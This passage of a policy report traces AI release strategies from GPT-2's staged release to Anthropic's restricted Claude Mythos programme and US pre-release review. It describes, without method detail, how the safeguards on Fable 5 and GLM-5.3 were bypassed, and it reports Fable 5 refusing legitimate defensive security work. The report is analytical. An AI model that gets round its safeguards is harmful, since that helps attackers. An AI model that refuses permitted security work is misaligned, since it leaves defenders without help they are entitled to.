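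OpenAI acknowledged from the start that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. In May it named the plan "staged release" and said that people could use the time between stages to study the models and see the effects of releasing them. In its final report, OpenAI added that the public would have time to become more suspicious of what it read.

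Shevlane describes another motive in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews. A senior OpenAI employee said the decision was partly symbolic. Staff expected much more dangerous models within a few years and wanted researchers to get used to holding work back before then.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
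| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| 20 August | 774 million | A first report and a template for sharing agreements |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and the final report |

OpenAI released the full model 264 days after announcing GPT-2, and Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) covered the release the same day. Nobody had a specific job to finish before each stage, unlike a software vendor, which has to finish a patch.

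### How convincing the text was

OpenAI gave four research groups early access to the larger models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that each agreement took extensive negotiation. Partners had to send OpenAI their manuscripts 30 days before submitting them, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

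Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed the models' news stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, each continuing the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about a seized North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray text such as advertisements, but nobody picked out the best stories. For each model, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers combined these ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

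The average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million one and 6.91 for the full model. The last two scores did not differ significantly, and OpenAI cited the small gap as a reason to release the full model. With 200 readers per model and a single news topic, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The full model also produced more of the most convincing stories, with 19 perfect scores against 14.

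Many readers excused errors they noticed if the story seemed plausible. Some suspected fake news, but none said that a machine had written it. In an earlier test, a person chose the better outputs, as a propagandist presumably would. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group found those articles credible, compared with 83% for real *Times* articles.

The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism trained GPT-2 further on the writings of white supremacists, jihadists, anarchists and Marxist-Leninists. The resulting models used each movement's vocabulary and mostly kept to its ideology. In a small test, an existing detector missed most of their output but almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated. A few flagged posts from one account would therefore still be good grounds for suspicion.

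### Detectors and the search for misuse

OpenAI's simple detector from May could tell the smallest model's text from human writing with 88% accuracy and the full model's with 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. By November, a better detector had reached about 95%.

An accuracy of 95% fell short of the 99.9 to 99.99% that OpenAI had estimated in August a working system would need. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them written by machines. A detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds of post catches 9,500 of the machine-written posts and wrongly flags 49,500 posts by people. At 99.9%, it catches 9,990 and wrongly flags 990. OpenAI therefore advised websites to also look at other signals, such as how quickly an account writes and how many accounts share an internet address.

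OpenAI published the better detector on the same day as the full model, so the delay gave websites no time to install it first.

OpenAI also watched public forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, mostly because of the press coverage, but they showed little technical skill. These discussions had declined by mid-May, and OpenAI found no working code for misuse. It acknowledged that it could not observe state-backed groups this way, and knew several governments had experimented with the model.

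### Why the delay leaked

In late May a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a similar model built to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it. They had begun only in April. They held back the largest version but published the training code and gave the model to researchers who asked by email.

In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, said he had copied the full GPT-2 and planned to publish it. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, called him but did not fully persuade him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of future AI, then argued that GPT-2 itself was fairly harmless but that a habit of caution would matter later. Leahy immediately changed his mind. His copy turned out to be much weaker than the original.

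On 22 August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model the same size as the full GPT-2. By standard measures it was slightly worse than the original but better than the 774-million-parameter version that OpenAI had released two days earlier. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, says that the students had no previous experience with language models and adapted Grover's code. It puts the cost of training at about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided free. The whole project used about $500,000 worth because the students trained ten models, the first of which was the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that someone willing to wait more than a month could train such a model for under $10,000.

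The students published their copy because they thought many others could make one, so withholding it would achieve little. They also considered large language models the best available tool for countering machine-written text. Their replacement for OpenAI's unpublished training data remained useful for much longer than the model. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that the dataset had almost 500,000 downloads a month.

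In September the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model whose output was easier to steer. Shevlane estimates that staged release kept a model like the full GPT-2 from malicious users for four to seven months, and calls it a partial success. The delay was 189 days if it ended with the Brown release, rather than the 264 days until OpenAI released the full model. OpenAI kept to its schedule for the last eleven weeks, even though comparable models were available, because it wanted to give other developers a complete test case.

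The restriction encouraged some of the copying. The Grover team and the Brown students wanted to study GPT-2 and built their own models after failing to get the access they needed. In Commey's terms, withholding the model raised the rate at which substitutes appeared. Google also had a commercial reason to help, because papers about large models trained on its chips advertised those chips.

Several companies cooperated with the staged release. Hugging Face and AI21 matched OpenAI's schedule, and Nvidia published the code for a model five times as large as GPT-2 but withheld the trained parameters. Shevlane argues that companies find such cooperation easier than universities do, because their managers can block a release and their lawyers and publicists worry about the consequences.

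### Publicity stunt or useful precedent?

Academic researchers reacted mostly with scorn. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, summarised their complaints the day after the announcement. They said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get media attention. The first complaint was fair about the method, which scaled up earlier work, but less fair about the text the model produced, which was clearly better than before. The second is hard to settle from outside, because even an honest warning that a model is dangerous makes it sound impressive.

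Researchers also resented that journalists had tried GPT-2 before they could. Cohen argued in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2019) that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, thought keeping such models from researchers was the greatest danger.

OpenAI's results only partly support them. Its best detector used a different kind of model, which cannot write text, and worked better than one using a GPT-2 of similar size. To train a detector, researchers mainly needed samples of GPT-2's writing, and OpenAI had published hundreds of thousands in May. But a language model can choose its words by several methods, and a detector trained on samples from one method sometimes did no better than guessing on samples from another. Researchers who wanted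 to try other methods on the full model needed the model itself, or at least more flexible access than OpenAI offered.

Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release was of little use because GPT-2 was so easy to replicate, but she saw some value in the precedent. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, a group that included OpenAI, called the release a useful experiment because it made researchers debate when to publish. Clark defended it by saying that the field would need past examples to learn from and had to start creating them.

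The precedent had some effect. Google, Microsoft and Facebook each later withheld a model, or part of one, because of possible harm. The argument from precedent also persuaded Leahy, although the argument about GPT-2's own dangers had not. But if the first warning looks exaggerated, people can learn to ignore later ones.

### Did the delay prevent any harm?

In November 2019 OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". On its own, this cannot show whether the delay worked, because little misuse of the full model would have been expected while it was unavailable, whether or not it was dangerous.

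The period after people could download such a model is more informative. If the delay had been preventing a surge of fake news, the surge should have started soon after the Brown release in August or the full release in November. According to The Decoder's 2026 retrospective, *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the feared harms never materialised. The most likely explanation is that GPT-2 was not useful enough to propagandists for the delay to matter much. Its output was unreliable, and making it consistently convincing took a lot of human work. However, some misuse may have gone unnoticed, because people don't recognise a successful fake article as fake.

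There is little sign that the delay left defenders better prepared when the full model came out. The better detector arrived too late and was not accurate enough to use alone, and nobody measured whether the public had become more sceptical.

None of this makes the decision unreasonable. In February 2019 OpenAI didn't know how people would use the model, and it learned something from each stage. Like the advisory board in the H5N1 dispute, OpenAI used the time mainly to reassess the danger. Staged release works only if the smaller versions are a good guide to the larger ones. That seems to have been true of GPT-2, but the method would fail if a dangerous ability appeared only in the largest version.

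### From staged release to hosted access

With GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI instead kept the model on its own servers and let customers send it text and receive replies. The developer of a hosted model can see how people use it, cut off those who abuse it and improve the safeguards later, none of which is possible once people have downloaded the model. GPT-3 also cost roughly a hundred times as much to train as the Brown students' copy of GPT-2, which made it much harder for students with donated computing time to copy.

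According to The Decoder, other developers also stopped withholding models and instead tested them before launch, trained them to refuse harmful requests and published safety reports. OpenAI later said its approach had reduced misuse compared with a more hands-off one, but admitted it had been slow to act where it lacked clear policies.

Hosting protects a model only while the parameters stay secret. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the parameters, and someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The term "staged release" has meanwhile become vaguer, which the forum post *Staged release* criticizes. When Anthropic returned to restricted release with Claude Mythos in 2026, the stages were groups of users instead of model sizes.

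## Claude Mythos: access for defenders before the public

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. In a few weeks the model had found thousands of unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic gave the model to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Unlike the early users of GPT-2, these organisations had a specific job, to find and repair flaws before attackers got a similar model.

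### From 50 organisations to general release

Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), participants could scan their own software and the open-source code they relied on, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million worth of free use. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The period of restricted access had no end date. Anthropic wanted to offer such models to everyone eventually, but first it needed safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

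| Date in 2026 | Days since launch | Change in access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | 56 | Anthropic announces about 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | 63 | The public gets Claude Fable 5, and vetted defenders get Claude Mythos 5 |
| 6 October | 182 | Security teams can apply for one of three tiers of access |

The organisations added in June came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

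Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* explains that Fable 5 passes requests for help with risky security or biology tasks to an older, weaker model. So after 63 days the public had most of the model's abilities but, as long as the safeguards worked, not its skill at hacking. For hacking, defenders kept their head start until someone else released a comparable model without effective safeguards.

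### Differential access

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes Glasswing as a "differential access" programme, an idea policy researchers had worked out in detail in 2025. In Commey's model, a restriction can hinder defenders more than it hinders sophisticated attackers. Differential access addresses this problem: the developer should restrict the model and also work to get it to defenders.

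How tightly a developer should restrict a capability depends on how dangerous it is. For low-risk capabilities, the developer can promote access, for example with open releases or discounts for defenders. For riskier ones, it can manage access by checking who users are and monitoring what they do. For the most dangerous ones, it can deny access by default and make exceptions for a few defenders.

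The developer then has to choose the defenders. The best candidates can keep the model secure and do work that protects many other people, as a maker of widely used software does. If a hospital has few security staff, a government or security company could instead run the model against its systems and tell the hospital what to fix. The developer could also offer weaker tools that are safe to distribute widely.

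Glasswing started with access denied by default and had moved towards managed access by October, whereas OpenAI used managed access from the start. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the programme on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. A week after Glasswing began, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme would grow to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. They could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to be more permissive about security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what a model can do to checking who is using it.

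OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the British and American government institutes that test AI models. In May it began a limited preview of a successor, described in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026). The programme later became part of OpenAI Daybreak, under which OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen security more widely. Approved users of GPT-6.1 Terra can make the model refuse less often by including a setting in their requests. Requests without the setting get the standard safeguards.

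OpenAI's approach reached far more defenders in April than Anthropic's. But each additional user adds an account that a criminal could steal, so the approach depends heavily on good identity checks and monitoring.

### What the partners found

By 22 May, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws (those of high or critical severity), according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026). Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

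Partners were also releasing more patches. The latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many as usual. But Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws its partners had fixed. A count of flaws also doesn't show how many attacks the patches prevented, because attackers might never have found most of the flaws.

Companies that own the code they scan can fix it quickly. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that Anthropic sells, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities using a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7. Fixing open-source software takes longer because the person who finds a flaw usually has to persuade a volunteer to fix it.

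### From finding a flaw to fixing it

Anthropic itself used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model finds crashes and suspected flaws, and one of six outside security firms reproduces each one and judges how serious it is. Someone then checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report for the project's maintainer, who has to assess it and write a patch, as with any other disclosure. Some maintainers ask for unchecked findings and do the first steps themselves.

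The May figures below come from The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* and the November ones from Anthropic's public dashboard. They cover flaws of every severity, including some that other Claude models found.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
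| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, sent without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, the outside firms had reviewed about a sixth of the candidates and confirmed 6,009 findings. Maintainers had received only 1,862 of these. Some of the rest were duplicates or had already been reported, but many were waiting because Anthropic and the firms could not report them any faster.

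Patching was slower still. Between the two dates, maintainers received reports of about 150 more flaws a week and patched about 23. The backlog of reported but unpatched flaws rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear it even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged also fell, from 91% to 71%, which suggests that many were falling behind on reading them.

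By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic said the number was low because most reports were still well within the 90-day deadline, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who do this work were already overloaded. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

The first reason was a good one in May but explains much less in November. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, most of those flaws would still have been unpatched more than five months later. The backlog is probably smaller than it looks, because some of the unchecked reports were false alarms and Anthropic doesn't learn of every fix. But the gap between 150 reports and 23 patches a week is too large for false alarms and unknown fixes to explain fully.

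Anthropic also said that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, it is too low because it leaves out slower repairs that were still under way.

### VulnCheck's check of the figures

VulnCheck, which sells data on software vulnerabilities, compared Anthropic's totals with Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. In June, VulnCheck noticed that the ledger showed 27 fixed flaws, while Anthropic's announcement mentioned 88 published security advisories. About five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixed flaws on the ledger, compared with 421 on the dashboard.

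Garrity suspects that Anthropic used AI to compile the ledger and didn't check it properly. Part of the gap could also come from timing, because Anthropic reveals which project a flaw is in only after the disclosure window closes. Until then, the ledger may list some patched flaws as merely reported. Neither explanation accounts for all the discrepancies Garrity found. For example, one of Anthropic's lists contained 82 official vulnerability numbers and another 70.

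The ledger also had more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones, which made Garrity doubt Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real. This argument is weaker, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that it withdraws an entry when the flaw was already known or when an edit creates a new entry, as well as when a finding was wrong. However, Anthropic did lower three of its totals in November after discovering that many reported findings duplicated its own earlier ones.

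Garrity's most useful finding is that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. An overloaded maintainer who trusts Claude's ratings would treat many ordinary flaws as urgent. Another 18 flaws already had patches by the time Anthropic reported them, so waiting for review had made those reports useless.

VulnCheck has a commercial interest in this subject, since its customers pay for help deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first, and Garrity's article ends with an invitation to try its product. But Garrity's count comes from a public ledger, so anyone can repeat it. Garrity also thinks AI is very useful for finding flaws, and disputes only how Anthropic has accounted for them.

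By November the dashboard's total had risen from 421 patches to 629. If the 421 dates from Anthropic's update of 26 August, maintainers were patching about 24 flaws a week before then and 21 a week afterwards, so the stream of reports had not made repairs any faster.

### How soon OpenAI caught up

Anthropic had expected another company to take 6 to 18 months to release a model as good at hacking as Mythos. It took less than a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*.

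The comparison comes from AISI, which tests models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in late April, finished in 2 of 10 attempts.

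AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* GPT-5.5 had a revised score of 3. The new Mythos version also finished Cooling Tower, a second simulation which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each, these scores are imprecise. The simulated networks also have no staff or software trying to stop the attack, so the tests don't show whether either model could break into a well-defended company.

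On the stronger version, Anthropic's lead lasted slightly longer than the first test suggested. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had surpassed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*.

Defenders kept their head start despite these models, because OpenAI also put safeguards on its public models and reserved the most permissive versions for approved users. But these models made the head start depend on the safeguards and security of two companies instead of one.

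### Has an open-weight model matched Mythos?

An open-weight model is a much greater threat to a head start because users can remove its safeguards. In July, AISI estimated that such models trailed by 4 to 7 months, based on models comparable to Anthropic's releases of November 2025 and February 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, agreed that the open-weight GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. AISI warned that its estimate did not show how soon open-weight models would match the larger jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

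For a while the jump looked hard to repeat. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 did not gain full control of its target in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at building exploits.

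In August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that in Anthropic's tests the model built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench. Mythos Preview did so in 56 of 410, a difference small enough to be chance. In another of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known flaws into an attack on Google's Chrome browser. Doing so took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a person's attention, and cost $20.40.

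Anthropic concluded that similarly capable models "have now arrived" (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The researchers used simple tricks that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on the Claude models they tested. They acknowledge that defenders can use GLM-5.3 too.

Other measurements differ on whether GLM-5.3 has fully caught up. The US government estimated that it trailed leading American systems by about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so that would put it level with the leading American systems of April, when Mythos Preview appeared. Epoch AI's estimate of 6 to 7 months, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, would put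 it at the level of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 complex attack scenarios. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

In November, two open-weight models matched or beat five commercial models at finding flaws planted in web applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. This is weaker evidence of parity with Mythos, because the test included only commercial models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, and all the models worked within an attack system that the testing company had built.

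GLM-5.3 has therefore matched Mythos Preview at building exploits on at least one demanding test, but perhaps not at hacking in general. By that measure, the head start lasted four to five months, which is less than the 24 weeks recommended in Landolt and colleagues' game but within the range AISI had measured for earlier models.

Z.ai also gave defenders a head start. It delayed the release by two weeks for safety testing, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the lab gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Maintainers need about two weeks to patch one serious flaw, by Anthropic's optimistic average, and users would still have had to install the patch.

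### Was Mythos Preview much better than other models?

The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), he denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also found it strange that maintainers had patched so few of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust its figures without seeing the details. Anthropic had anticipated this kind of criticism, saying that details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold the details for a time, but it meant outsiders could not check the claims during the public debate.

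Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from building an exploit for it, two abilities that the debate often confuses. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them about exploits, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they had seen results for an early version of Mythos Preview, or from tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

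The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 major organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities published in May was 3.6 times the 2025 average. But Glasswing also provided up to $100 million worth of computing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much computing. The security company AISLE reported that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes two studies with this kind of result. Recognising a flaw that somebody has already found is presumably easier than finding it in a large program, so these studies don't show that small models could replace Mythos.

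The most direct comparison comes from curl, a data-transfer tool that its maintainers had already scanned with several other AI tools. Mythos reported five vulnerabilities, but only one, a minor one, was real. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found problems better than the earlier tools. However, curl is only one project, and it had been checked unusually well. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably lies mainly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter.

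Schneier's doubts about the model's advantage at finding flaws are therefore reasonable, but he overstated them, since nobody had data good enough to rule out an advantage. They are not a strong argument against restricting the model. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic worried mainly about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks. The evidence of a jump is strongest for that ability.

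This distinction also affects how much the restriction harmed everyone else. If older public models can find most of the same flaws, defenders outside Glasswing could have started work without Mythos. They mainly lacked its ability to build exploits, which helps defenders confirm that a flaw is real but helps attackers much more. On this view, the restriction harmed outsiders less than critics feared, but exclusive access also helped the partners less than one might infer from the 10,000 flaws. The free computing may have been just as important to the partners as exclusive access.

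### Defenders left outside

Glasswing had about 200 member organisations after its June expansion. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. By that estimate, at most about one in a thousand of them had Mythos.

Anthropic said it kept the group small because the members maintain software that billions of people use, so each repair protects many organisations without access to the model. It also said that nobody had yet built safeguards strong enough for a wider release. In the meantime, it offered defenders tools that worked with its public models and planned to admit more organisations. According to Axios, the White House had also urged Anthropic not to widen access.

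The first reason is sound for software such as Firefox, which one company can repair for everyone. It does not apply to a water company whose control software no Glasswing member maintains, or to a hospital that can't install updates quickly. For them, the head start was useful only if they used it to improve their general security, for example by replacing old equipment or limiting who could log in. They could have done that without Mythos, and Glasswing did not pay for it.

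OpenAI's programme shows that a developer could admit thousands of defenders early. But the model OpenAI offered in April was weaker than Mythos Preview, so the programme doesn't show that Anthropic could safely have done the same that month. By October Anthropic had adopted a more similar approach, letting qualifying security teams apply for access.

### Safeguards that get in defenders' way

Defending a system often involves the same steps as attacking it. A security team may need to write an exploit to check whether a patch works, and it is hard to tell from the request who is asking. When Anthropic released Fable 5, its product manager Dianne Penn told Axios that the safeguards were "deliberately more conservative" at first and would sometimes pass legitimate security work to the weaker model. She expected this to happen less often as testing continued.

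The refusals during the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 had more serious consequences. Switching to the open-weight GLM-5.2 solved the staff's immediate problem and kept the company's records private. But CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about level with a commercial model from February, so the defenders were working with hacking knowledge some months out of date. They were also lucky that a capable open-weight model existed. Open-weight releases shorten defenders' head start, but they can also be the only tools available to defenders whom safeguards block.

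Anthropic's main answer to mistaken refusals is its Cyber Verification Program, which lets approved security professionals use its models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic expanded the program in October by introducing three tiers, and OpenAI's Daybreak works similarly. These programmes should prevent many mistaken refusals, but only for organisations that have already joined. A company that first applies during a break-in has to wait for approval while the attackers keep working.

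## Government review before an AI model is released

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger in the United States to notify the government and then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing it. In 2026 the US government began asking AI developers for early access to their most capable models, also for up to 30 days, but with few of the rules that enforce the merger waiting period.

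### Why companies wait before they merge

Before the Act, officials often learned of a merger after the companies had combined their staff, factories and records, which a court could not easily separate again. Now the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department see the plan before the companies merge. Within 30 days of receiving the required forms, officials either let the merger go ahead or demand more documents. They demand more in only a few percent of cases, but the wait then lasts until 30 days after the companies have handed everything over, which often takes months. When the wait ends, the companies can merge unless a court blocks the merger at the officials' request.

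A company that merges before the waiting period ends risks a fine of more than $50,000 a day. In January 2025 three oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.6 million because the buyers had taken control of parts of the seller's business too early. Officials, for their part, can't prolong the wait just by working slowly.

Merger officials also need little outside help to act on what they learn, because a judge's order is enough to stop the deal. An official who learns that a new AI model is good at hacking has only a warning, and software maintainers and hospitals still have to fix the vulnerable systems.

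### The White House and Mythos

Government control over AI releases began informally. In late April 2026 the White House told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to give Mythos to about 70 more organisations, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The main reasons given were security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. "Compute is not a constraint," Anthropic replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), adding that it was discussing new members with the government. On 2 June it announced about 150 new members, so the objection probably delayed their access by no more than about five weeks.

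Critics objected less to the decision than to how officials made it. The policy analyst Neil Chilson thought that refusing this one expansion did little harm but set a worrying precedent, because informal decisions favour companies with good connections. Anthropic also had no deadline to wait for and no published standard to meet.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

In early May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). President Trump then called off signing a broader order, saying he didn't want to slow innovation, and signed a revised version on 2 June. The original draft gave the government up to 90 days of access, while the companies wanted 14, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models*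 (2026).

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) applies to "covered frontier models", a category based only on a model's skill at hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. Officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to develop a classified test of hacking skill. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered.

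Under the order, developers may ask whether a model is covered, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The government gets the model first, then defenders it helps choose, and then everyone else. The order sets no length for the defenders' stage. News reports often described the arrangement as 30 days before public release, which leaves out that stage.

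The order also has no provision for what happens when the 30 days end. It gives officials no power to extend the period or refuse a release, and it expressly states that it creates no authority for mandatory licensing. On paper, a developer can release its model as soon as the period ends, or choose not to take part at all.

Commey's race between defenders and adversaries gives a rough idea of how much the argument over length mattered. These are the chances that defenders finish first, using the baseline figures from that paper:

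| Length of early access | Who wanted it | Chance that protection comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | AI companies | 9% |
| 30 days | The signed order | 18% |
| 90 days | The original draft | 42% |

The calculation assumes that defenders have the model from the first day. Under the order, only the government has it then, so the 30 days help a water company only if officials look for flaws on its behalf or tell it what to prepare for.

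### Two interventions before the framework was ready

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could stop a model without using the order. Anthropic had spent weeks testing Claude Fable 5's safeguards with US officials and others before releasing the model on 9 June. On 12 June the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer.

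The government's letter gave no details. Anthropic believed officials had heard of a way to get around the safeguards, essentially by asking Fable 5 to read a program and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this method found a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. This account comes from a company with a great deal at stake, but if it is right, the shutdown removed little that attackers couldn't get elsewhere.

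The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day, after 19 days. By then, Anthropic had promised new filters against harmful requests and early government access to future models, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*. The shutdown also cut off the vetted defenders who were using Mythos 5, and only some US organisations got it back before the end of June.

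On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and told officials who they were. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) calls this a short-term step that should not become the default, because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others. Quartz (2026) reports that the administration approved the public release before it began on 9 July. Officials don't appear to have published what they tested in those 13 days, or whether any defender used the time to fix anything.

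The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) had asked whether officials might use the voluntary review to impose "soft mandates". Both episodes suggest they could. An official who wants to stop a merger has to convince a judge, whereas Anthropic shut down its best models within hours of a letter that didn't explain the problem. Anthropic has said it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would include a power to block risky training.

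### A framework that outsiders can't read

A White House official said the AI framework was complete by its deadline at the start of August (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that staff went through it with invited companies on 4 August, but that the White House doesn't plan to publish it. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages in September. Marcus judged that these pages revealed the policy only "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

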